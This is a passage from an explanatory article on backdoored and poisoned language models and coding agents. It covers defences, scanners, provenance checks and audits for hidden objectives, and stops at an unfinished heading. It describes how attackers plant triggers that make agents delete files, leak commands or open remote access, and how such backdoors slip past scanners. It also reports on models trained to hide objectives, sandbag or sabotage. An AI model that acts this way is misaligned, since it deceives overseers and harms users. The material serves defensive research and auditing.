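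The researchers inserted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* on purpose, so, as critics often point out, the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces models that hide bad behaviour. This matters less for poisoning, where an attacker also inserts the backdoor on purpose. A more relevant limitation is that Hubinger's team controlled the training and could teach the behaviour thoroughly, while an outsider may get only a few hundred documents into the pretraining data.

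Later results are mixed. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and others poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of several models. A backdoor that made the models write gibberish after a rare phrase survived fine-tuning and training on people's preferences, but one that made them comply with harmful requests mostly did not. This may be because safety training contains many examples of refusing harmful requests but none of responding normally after the rare phrase.

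Souly and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. The team took models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the attack's success on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero on Pythia. But a vendor that hadn't discovered a backdoor wouldn't know, as the team did, which behaviour to correct.

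Training that does not target the backdoor can also work if there is enough of it. In the Llama experiments, 100,000 harmless examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. But when Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model to classify news, it still leaked system prompts about 40% of the time. It classified news with 91.55% accuracy, almost the same as a model without the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data is therefore worth doing, but customers cannot assume that it removes a backdoor.

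### Removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger

Antipov reported on three new defences against backdoors in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (November 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. One of them, from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026), is for defenders who know neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes and have no clean copy of the model. Li and Kim began by locating a backdoor inside a poisoned model.

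Language models consist of a stack of blocks. Each has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes the information at each token. Li and Kim found that the backdoor still worked after they undid the changes that poisoning had made to all the attention parts, but disappeared when they undid the changes to the MLP parts. They had to undo the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks to remove the backdoor, because many blocks each stored enough of it to activate it.

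Their defence works in four steps:

1. The defender makes several pairs of copies of the suspicious model. One copy in each pair learns a new, known backdoor, different for each pair, and the other trains only on clean data.
2. The defender subtracts the weights of the clean copy from those of the backdoored copy, which leaves roughly the changes caused by the poison.
3. The defender gives each component of the model a score, which is high if these changes are large and similar in every pair.
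4. The defender resets the components with the highest scores in the suspicious model and fine-tunes it briefly to repair any damage.

The score is the average size of the changes multiplied by how closely their directions agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a component has two weights and the defender made two pairs. If the change is (3, 4) in both pairs, each change has size 5 and the directions agree completely, so the score is 5 × 1 = 5. If the changes are (3, 4) and (−4, 3), each still has size 5 but they are at right angles, so the score is 5 × 0 = 0. By default, the method resets 8% of the MLP channels and uses only about 200 clean examples for the repair, according to the project's web page, *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors*.

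Li and Kim report that, in models with 7 to 13 billion weights, this consistently removed backdoors that changed the tone of answers, caused unjustified refusals or inserted malicious code. The method works only if the unknown backdoor uses the same components as the known ones. Li and Kim define a trigger as something inserted into the text of a prompt, so their results may not apply to a trigger like MetaBackdoor's.

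*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a simpler method based on a similar overlap. The defender plants a known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, which may also suppress an attacker's unknown backdoor. The overlap is between backdoors for the same task, so the defender may have to guess what the attacker wanted the model to do.

Removing a backdoor can make a model less safe. A defender who has examples of the trigger can find the direction in the model's internal values that separates inputs containing it from ordinary inputs, then delete that direction from the weights. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that this also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, because the deleted direction overlapped with the one for refusal. The paper proposes edits that leave refusals intact.

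Another defence in Antipov's article may suit vendors who suspect their data is poisoned but cannot find the poison. During training, the vendor steers any malicious behaviour into one extra part of the model, then switches that part off before release. Antipov reports that in most tests this cut the attacks' success rate from 100% to between 0 and 10%.

These methods all require access to a model's weights or its training, as does a scanner that Microsoft has built to detect backdoors (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, 2026). Customers of a closed model therefore depend on the vendor to use them.

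### What secrecy about training data achieves

Secrecy about training data makes poisoning harder to plan. An attacker who doesn't know which sites a vendor collects, or how it filters them, has to spread poisoned documents widely and hope that enough get through. But the attacker can safely guess that the vendor collects popular public sites, and writing 250 documents takes little effort. After the model's release, the attacker can send it the trigger to see whether the attack worked. Secrecy is more useful for fine-tuning data, whose sources are harder to guess, though it doesn't stop a contractor who already supplies some of that data from poisoning it.

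Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* advises companies to ask vendors how they control their data sources and look for poisoning, but customers cannot verify the answers if the training data is secret. A list of sources would help only a little, because a few hundred bad pages could come from otherwise reliable sites. If the text itself were available, someone who had discovered a trigger could search for it, see what the model had learned to do after it, and perhaps trace who published it. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether an outsider or the vendor planted the backdoor.

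Souly and colleagues argue that defenders have an advantage because an attacker must choose the poisoned text first, and defenders can then adapt how they inspect the dataset and the model. If a vendor shares its data with no one, only the vendor has this advantage, and it may not use it. The vendor could share the data confidentially with an auditor without revealing anything to attackers. Publishing the data after training would not help anyone poison the finished model, but it would show attackers which sites to target before the vendor trains the next one.

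## Backdoored models in public repositories

An attacker who has put a backdoor in a model has to get somebody to use it, and the simplest way is to upload the model to a public repository. The best-known repository, Hugging Face, hosts more than three million models, and anyone with an account can add one. Many are copies of well-known models that other people have trained further, for example to write better code or to answer questions the original refuses.

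Suppose a small company downloads one of these checkpoints, trains it on its own support tickets and sells the result as a coding assistant. Its customers see only the assistant, and the company may not tell them which model it started from. If the checkpoint has a backdoor, the attacker can reach people who have never heard of it. The company is also a victim, and may sincerely tell its customers that the model is safe.

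### Malware in model files

A downloaded model can contain ordinary malware, which runs when someone loads the file, or a backdoor in its weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends scanning as the first line of defence against malware. Malware scans do not detect a backdoor in the weights.

Loading a model file can run malicious code if the file's format allows it. Developers long saved models in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object and can include other commands. Opening a stranger's pickle file is therefore about as risky as running a stranger's program. Newer formats such as Safetensors avoid this by storing the weights as plain data.

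In February 2024 the security firm JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave a remote party control of any computer that loaded it. JFrog thought that model's uploader might have been a researcher. In February 2025 another firm, ReversingLabs, found two more malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that let malicious models run code, but this is not evidence that anyone exploited it.

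Attackers can also use a model's chat template, a small program supplied with the model that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. A template can add instructions that the user never sees. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a security researcher's scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. In November 2026, the researcher found five malicious models that used this method, from two accounts and with 2,428 downloads in total.

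- In three models, with 482 downloads, the template waited for a particular phrase in the user's message. It then added a fake system instruction that told any agent able to run commands to download and run a script.
- The other two, with 1,946 downloads, had a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely attached to the end of the file, where loading software never looks. On 26 November the attacker changed their templates so that the model would start every answer with a command for the user to run, which would extract the program and start it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), copies downloaded before that date contain the program but not the instruction.

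To a user, the models triggered by a phrase would look just like models with backdoors in their weights. But a template is readable code, so a careful company could have found the backdoor by reading it. Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the scanning tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data, so this rate doesn't measure how many models have backdoors in their weights.

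### Tampering with the weights

The best-known early demonstration of a tampered model in a repository is PoisonGPT, which the French company Mithril Security published in July 2023. Its staff edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The model's other answers and its score on a standard test hardly changed. They uploaded the edited model under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing, to show how easily someone could download it by mistake. Mithril was developing a product for proving where a model came from, so it had a commercial interest in the demonstration, but anyone could check the result.

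Backdoors can do more damage in agents, which run commands, than in a model like PoisonGPT, which gave a wrong answer to one question. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a method that needs no training. The attacker finds a few neurons that the model rarely uses and edits their weights so that a trigger makes the model write a command. In a test reported in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, a Microsoft researcher changed ten neurons in an agent with eight billion weights and asked it to repair a server program. The agent worked normally for three turns, but when a routine error message appeared, it issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

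Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack. An attacker needs write access to the weights, which a stolen account or a compromised storage system could provide. The method therefore also threatens companies that train their own models.

### Coding agents that run an attacker's commands

In November 2026 Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which warns about attacks on the later stages of training and discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of its researchers also worked with colleagues at Northeastern University on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed experiment with an attack of the same name. The team ran the compromised agents in isolated environments and did not upload the models, so the results do not come from an observed attack.

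A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that connects the model to tools. The model requests an action, such as reading a file or running a command, in a fixed format. The harness carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished. The harness often has all the permissions of the user who started it, and in that case a backdoored model can do anything on the computer that the user can.

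The team used two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 4 and 9 billion weights, both small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They fine-tuned them on records of a larger model solving about 2,400 coding tasks. In the poisoned records, the agent encountered a trigger in the result of one of its actions and responded with the attacker's command. The trigger can be in a file that the agent reads during a normal task, so the user does not have to type anything unusual.

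Syros and colleagues then planted the trigger in five open-source projects absent from the training data and gave the agents harmless tasks in them. The table shows how often the command ran and did what the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's aim | Poisoned records per 100 clean ones | 4-billion model | 9-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the project's files | 25 | 63.4% | 49.2% |
| | 50 | 84.4% | 94.0% |
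| Leak every command run afterwards | 25 | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| | 50 | 94.8% | 84.1% |
| Let the attacker connect to the computer | 25 | 44.3% | 57.9% |
| | 50 | 89.7% | 89.0% |

These shares of poison are far higher than in Souly and colleagues' experiments, where 250 documents in a huge dataset were enough. Here, the team also added a matching clean record for each poisoned one, so at the higher rate poisoned records made up 50 / (100 + 50 + 50) = 25% of the final set. The attacker in this experiment publishes the finished checkpoint and so controls all the fine-tuning data, whereas an outsider would struggle to supply a quarter of somebody else's.

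The agents almost never ran the command without the trigger, though the larger model did so in 5% of trials in the remote-connection test at the higher rate. When the attacker aimed to leak commands or open a connection, the agent could also complete the user's task, so the user might have no reason to check the log.

Testing the model in the wrong harness can miss the backdoor. The team had trained it on records from Anthropic's Claude Code, where the command-leaking version succeeded 97% of the time with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one. In OpenAI's Codex, which uses a different format for commands, the rates fell to 37.3% and 63.0%. The team also built a version that activated only when Claude Code offered the model one particular tool. It succeeded 62.8% and 95.0% of the time when the tool was present, and never when it was absent. A company that tested this model in its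 own software, without that tool, would see nothing wrong even if it had guessed the trigger.

The poisoned records included reasoning traces that openly mentioned the trigger. When the team left this out, the attack's success rate in the unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. So anyone who read the reasoning of a working backdoored model would have a good chance of noticing the backdoor. But Syros and colleagues cite other research in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked innocent, and customers of a closed service may see only a summary of the reasoning.

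### Would a buyer notice a worse model?

Implanting the backdoor made both models worse at coding. The team then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks to repair the damage. The table gives average scores on two standard tests, TerminalBench-Lite (working in a terminal) and SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software).

| Model | Test | Original | With backdoor | After repair |
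|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9 billion | TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

Syros and colleagues conclude that the repair recovers most or all of the loss. That is fair for the smaller model, but the larger one recovered very little by this measure. Its results look much better without the attempts that ran out of time (57.8 against the original's 51.3 on the first test, and 57.9 against 59.2 on the second), but a buyer waiting for an answer would count those as failures. The originals also had no extra training of this kind, so the smaller model's gain on TerminalBench-Lite does not show that the backdoor leaves performance unharmed, although an attacker could truthfully advertise the gain.

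After the repair, the backdoor still had success rates of 96.2% and 83.8%. The company in the example should therefore not expect its own training on support tickets to remove a backdoor. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, cites other studies in which backdoors persisted after a model was adapted to a new task. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that agent backdoors planted in pretraining can also survive later training on clean data.

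### BadBone: a backdoor that waits for the buyer

BadBone, an attack on image classifiers, relies on the buyer to activate the backdoor by adapting the model. It targets buyers who use prompt learning, a method that takes little compute, keeps the model's weights fixed, and learns something to add to each input. For example, a factory could adapt a model that recognises everyday objects to inspect parts by learning a pattern to add to every photograph and treating some of the model's original categories as "sound part" and others as "faulty part".

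The backdoor works only if the buyer has adapted the model in this way and the input contains the attacker's trigger. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger worked on adapted models close to 99% of the time on standard image tests. In one test before adaptation, it worked 0.10% of the time, the same rate as for a clean model.

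The researchers tried six published defences on their poisoned models:

- Neural Cleanse and ABS, which look for signs of a hidden trigger, rated all six models they checked as clean.
- MNTD, a detector trained on examples of clean and backdoored models, caught the larger models of one type but missed most of the others.
- CLP, which removes suspicious parts of a network, suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to rely on.
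- D-BR, which tries to remove the backdoor by further training, left it in place.
- NAD retrains a model with a cleaner copy as its teacher. Help Net Security gives no separate result for it, but reports that most of the poisoned models passed the defences as clean.

A buyer who scans a model on arrival and then adapts it puts into use a system that has not been scanned. The obvious precaution is to scan it again after adaptation. The researchers list several defences that still need work, including tests that separate the effects of the prompt from those of the trigger.

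BadBone is a laboratory demonstration, and it requires the buyer to use prompt learning and to match categories in the way the supplier recommends. The attacker also needs a fair idea of what the buyer will use the model for. In one case where the attacker's practice data was too different from the buyer's, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was nearly useless at its real task, which the buyer would have noticed. Suppliers often learn what a client wants a model for, so they are better placed to carry out this attack than a stranger uploading to Hugging Face.

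### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that uses three signals to look for backdoors in open-weight language models without knowing the trigger or its effect.

*Attention and certainty.* In the attention parts of a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger exchange information mainly with one another and largely ignore the rest of the prompt. The model also becomes unusually certain of its answer. Entropy measures this. If the possible next tokens have probabilities pᵢ,

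H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

When four tokens are equally likely, the entropy H is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one token's probability to 97% and leaves the others at 1% each, H falls to about 0.24 bits. A poem can normally begin with many different words, so a sharp drop in H when a user requests one is suspicious.

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially strongly. When a tester gives a backdoored model only the special markers that normally surround a conversation, the model often outputs fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger.

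Part of a trigger, or a misspelt version of it, often activates the backdoor too, and in some models a single token is enough. This makes triggers much easier to search for. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.3 × 10¹³ possible three-token triggers, but only 32,000 single tokens to try.

The scanner gets the model to write out memorised text, then extracts the phrases that stand out. It scores each phrase by how strongly it produces the three signals and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. The defender can then put the top candidates into ordinary prompts and see how the model responds. The scanner only runs the model, so it needs much less compute than methods that calculate gradients or train the model further.

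Microsoft tested its backdoor scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, some clean and some with backdoors it had planted, and reports that the scanner was effective and raised few false alarms. The announcement gives no detection rates, so a company cannot tell from it how much to trust a clean result. Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It works less well when the trigger makes a model write insecure code, because the code differs each time.

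*Kerkoporta*'s commands are fixed, which should make them easier for the scanner to find, but Syros and colleagues' evaluation did not include it. Lazarus looks harder to detect because the attacker edits the weights directly, leaving no poisoned examples for the model to memorise and leak. MetaBackdoor's trigger is the length of the input, which no list of phrases could contain. Under their assumptions, the proofs described earlier rule out every efficient scanner for certain kinds of model.

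### Provenance and signatures

Since no scan is conclusive, a company also needs to know where its model came from. Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with the model it is supposedly based on. Legitimate fine-tuning changes most weights a little, while a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few groups of weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the researcher behind Lazarus, told Help Net Security that AI agents can spot such edits if asked to look, but that reliable detection requires the original weights.

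Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at security company Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for auditing by AI agents. He added that catching experimental edits does not show that auditors would catch an attacker who had planned for an audit. Comparison also seems less useful against *Kerkoporta*, because that backdoor comes from fine-tuning and its changes may look like those from any other fine-tuning.

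Publishers can also sign their models digitally. This would have exposed PoisonGPT to anyone who checked for EleutherAI's signature, and it would reveal a Lazarus edit made in storage after signing. But an attacker who publishes a backdoored checkpoint under their own name can sign it validly. Attackers could also sign a backdoored model using a publisher's stolen credentials. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports a similar attack on software in June 2026, when attackers hijacked the credentials used to publish Red Hat packages and released malicious versions of 32 packages with integrity signatures.

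A maker's reputation or country is a poor guide to whether a model has a backdoor if someone else has since altered the model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used a LoRA adapter to plant backdoors in five open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba in China, OpenAI in the United States and Cohere in Canada. Every model he checked inserted malicious code into the software he had targeted.

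### What customers of a closed service can do

The customers of the company in the example cannot scan its model, compare its weights or read its chat template. They can ask for a provenance record with the original checkpoint's name and fingerprint, and a list of who changed the model afterwards and how they tested it. If the original is public, customers can download and scan it. But that scan would not cover the company's own changes or prove that the company answers their requests with a model built from it, since vendors can keep the underlying model secret or switch to another. An auditor with access to the company's servers could check the changes and which model is in use, and scan that model.

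Customers can also limit what the agent may do, even if they know nothing about the model. Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment, restricting their network connections and requiring a person to approve risky commands. If the agent works on a copy of a project, it cannot delete the original. If it can connect only to a short list of addresses, it will have trouble sending data to an attacker or giving them access. Approval is weaker protection, because someone who approves hundreds of commands a day may stop reading them.

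Customers can impose all of these limits only if the agent runs on their own computers. If it runs on the vendor's servers, they can still decide which files and accounts it can access. None of this prevents an attack like Mada's, in which the agent uses only the permission to write code that it needs for its job. The customer then has to review the code as carefully as if a stranger had written it.

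## Finding a hidden objective with and without access to the weights

Customers who cannot inspect a model depend on someone who can, and what that person finds depends partly on what the vendor lets them see. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a relevant experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and deny having it, then asked four teams to identify the objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

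### An objective made of 52 invented biases

Vendors often train a language model using a reward model, which scores the language model's answers in place of human raters. If the reward model has odd preferences, the language model can earn high scores by matching them, even when this makes its answers worse. Marks's team invented 52 such preferences. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* gives two examples: chocolate in recipes, whether or not it suits the dish, and Python variable names in a style most Python programmers avoid.

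The training had three stages, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, followed when they built a public copy of the model:

1. The model learned about the biases from invented documents that described them.
2. The researchers trained it to exploit the biases in its answers, but left five of them out of this stage.
3. They tried many ways of getting it to reveal its objective, and trained it not to.

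The five omitted biases were used to test whether the model had learned a general aim. After the second stage, the public copy exploited these more often too, although it had only read about them. This suggests that it had learned the aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits. One of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so the objective included concealing such flaws.

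### Which methods worked

VentureBeat reports that the team with only API access failed despite extensive efforts. It doesn't say how long the other three teams took, though Marks spoke of teams spending "a few days" on audits of this kind. Only one team was limited to queries, so its failure could be partly due to skill or luck. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success does not show which mattered more.

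The data contained the invented documents, so searching it was a natural approach. A team that noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe could search for similar oddities and find a document that explained them.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal values down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable topics, so an auditor can see which topics are active while the model answers an innocent question. The researchers found features that became active when the model was apparently drawing on its hidden objective.

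Questioning the model worked better when it was not answering as the assistant. The team had trained it to keep its objective secret in that role, but not when writing the user's next message, and these messages sometimes revealed the objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Marks's team got information about the biases in 1.2% of these messages, and in 11.4% of samples where the model continued a third-person text about the assistant. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 user messages, or 25 third-person continuations, for a 95% chance of at least one revealing sample, and would then have to recognise it.

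These methods don't need the weights, but they need an interface that lets the auditor write part of the conversation in an unusual format. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) class this as black-box access in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, but note that it goes beyond standard APIs. They trained models to keep three kinds of secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender. Writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue was the most effective way to extract the secrets. Tools that read the model's internal values also helped, but less.

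### Automated auditors and a better-hidden objective

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an AI agent that can play it repeatedly, starting fresh each time. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and interpret its internal activations, and it found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early guess, but running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both the data search and the interpretability tools were key to its success, which suggests that both kinds of access helped the human teams too. Anthropic used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may be lower on other models.

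Sheshadri and colleagues trained the public copy of the model to conceal its objective, then tried each of the two role-changing methods on it 100 times. The success rates fell almost to zero. A sparse autoencoder still found a feature that became active when the model exploited biases as different as adding needless decimals and recommending films, but the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. Nobody ran an auditing game on the copy, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have understood what the feature meant.

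### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A method that finds a hidden objective in one model may fail on another. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The stronger method also used earlier confessions as examples of what to avoid. This gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

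An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives its overall success rate with six of these sets. The three most successful tools used a second model to write many varied prompts.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Needs the weights? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
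| Continuing a given start of an answer, with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Results of a general automated test | No | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal values to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

An attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. If a real auditor reported ten possible faults and only one existed, the vendor would have to do a lot of work to find it.

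The agent's success also depended on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that read or changed internal values raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it on models with the stronger training.

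These results seem to contradict the 2025 experiment, in which the teams with the weights won. One likely reason is that none of the 13 sets of tools included a search of the training data. The agent also used its tools badly, never continuing raw text in two thirds of the attempts where it could do so without a second model's help. Adjusting the models to be more honest often made them admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then pursued. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may use such tools better.

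One of the 14 behaviours resembles a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that used the weights helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users from Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. When the models had the weaker training against confessing, the agent succeeded with this method in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on the other. Microsoft's backdoor scanner uses a similar weakness by looking for possible triggers in text the model has memorised.

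### From hidden objectives to secret triggers

Anyone who asked Marks's model for enough recipes would have noticed that it added chocolate. The hard part was working out what this had in common with dozens of other odd behaviors. A backdoor with a secret trigger is a different problem, because an auditor without the trigger may see no odd behavior at all.

An audit can find even quite rare behaviour if the behaviour appears without a trigger. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor then read the most suspicious conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours. In its own report, the agent identified only one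 of the three saboteurs, because it averaged over so many conversations that the evidence against the other two disappeared.

Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did. An audit of 2,000 conversations will contain about 20 examples of misbehavior if the model misbehaves in 1% of conversations, but almost certainly none if it misbehaves only after a 100-bit password.

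Two other experiments tested behaviour that depends on a hidden condition. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere examined five models. Two of the models performed worse than they could on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly using queries and readings of internal values, and two when they could also train the models. Tossing a coin for each model would classify 2.5 correctly on average.

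Training was still the most useful method. A single correct example was enough to restore both models' full performance, although it sometimes improved the harmless models too. But training may not work as well on backdoors. A password-locked model behaves badly on ordinary inputs unless it is given the password, whereas a backdoored model behaves badly when it sees a trigger. Training on ordinary inputs can correct a model's behaviour on those inputs, but may not change what it does after a trigger.

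Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician in harmful ways, but only in narrow circumstances. Auditors who did not know which politician it was never discovered this with any of five standard questioning methods, even when they knew the circumstances. Those who knew the politician succeeded in at most 17% of attempts with any one method. A language model that read samples of the training data picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, but it raised more false alarms as that share fell.

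Such a small sample would not have been enough for Souly and colleagues' largest model. Its 250 poisoned documents were hidden among the equivalent of about 155 million, so a random sample of 100 would have had about a 1 in 6,200 chance of including any of them. An auditor would have to screen the entire dataset, which is expensive but possible for someone with access to it. Searching the data would not reveal a backdoor inserted by editing the weights.

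The failure in the 2025 experiment therefore tells us more about backdoors than the successes do. The team that could only query the model failed to explain behaviour it could see, so it would probably do no better with behaviour it could not see. The other three teams succeeded partly because their data included the documents behind the objective and the relevant features were active on everyday questions. A backdoor may provide neither clue, and for some kinds of model, researchers have proved that even having the weights does not help.

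Access to internal values may be more useful after release, when someone uses the trigger. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values could detect models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. A vendor could run such a classifier continuously, although it is unclear whether it would work on a model trained to evade it.

### Are queries enough for an audit?

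Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone are not enough to audit a model. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Queries can reveal a fault but cannot prove that there are none. A vendor that knows the tests in advance can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues add that many query-only attacks are inefficient versions of methods that use the weights. Researchers calculated some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open-weight models, then tried them on the closed ones. For backdoors, Casper and colleagues recommend altering a model's internal values directly. An auditor might find an alteration that produces the bad behaviour without finding the input that triggers it.

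Vendors reply that deeper access could let someone steal the model. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act, Google also claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues more carefully for queries, partly because they carry less risk than deeper access.

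Queries also test the actual product, which may differ from the file of weights an auditor is given. That is a reason to use both. Vendors could also cite *AuditBench*, where the three best tools needed only queries. But all three required an interface that lets auditors write parts of the conversation that ordinary users cannot, so citing this result would commit vendors to providing more access than most customers get.

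### Protecting the weights during an audit

Vendors have several ways to let auditors examine a model without giving them a copy. Some help auditors find a backdoor, while others mainly establish which model the auditor or customer is using.

| Arrangement | Could it reveal a backdoor? | Does it confirm which model customers use? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on the vendor's premises | Yes, especially if the data or records contain traces of it | Only if inspectors can also check the live servers |
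| Interface to the model's internal values | Sometimes, but not through the training records | No, because the vendor chooses which model to connect |
| Secure enclave | Only if the tests run inside it can | Yes, if the live service also runs in one |
| Cryptographic proof for each answer | No | Yes, for every answer with a valid proof |

Inspection on the vendor's premises offers the best chance of finding a backdoor, because inspectors who suspect something in the model can also examine the data and code and talk to the staff. Casper and colleagues compare it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. They also suggest that a vendor's employees may be a greater risk to its secrets than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

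*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems could summarise anything too sensitive to show at all. This would be risky in a search for backdoors, because a summary might omit the one strange line that reveals the backdoor. The auditors could first test the summarising system on records in which they had hidden a fault.

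Remote access is cheaper, but an interface that exposes internal values can leak the weights. Suppose it shows the exact numbers that enter a neuron and their weighted sum. If the inputs (1, 2) give 8 and the inputs (3, 1) give 9, then

w₁ + 2w₂ = 8 and 3w₁ + w₂ = 9,

so the weights are 2 and 3. In the same way, about 4,096 sufficiently varied queries would reveal all the weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs. A vendor can reduce this risk by limiting the number of queries or returning only the results of a test, such as how many inputs activated a certain feature. Casper and colleagues propose that vendors should be able to object to particular requests, with somebody else deciding who is right. They also describe a system in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.

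A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents the rest of the computer cannot read. The vendor loads the weights, the auditor loads the tests, and only the agreed results come out. The chip can also sign a statement that identifies the program and weights it has loaded. An enclave can therefore hide the weights from the auditor and the tests from the vendor, which makes it harder for the vendor to prepare a model for the tests. Both sides must trust the chip's maker, though, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware.

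None of these arrangements guarantees that the vendor has shown the auditors everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Hiding a deliberately planted backdoor would be deception of this kind. The paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

### Proving which model is running

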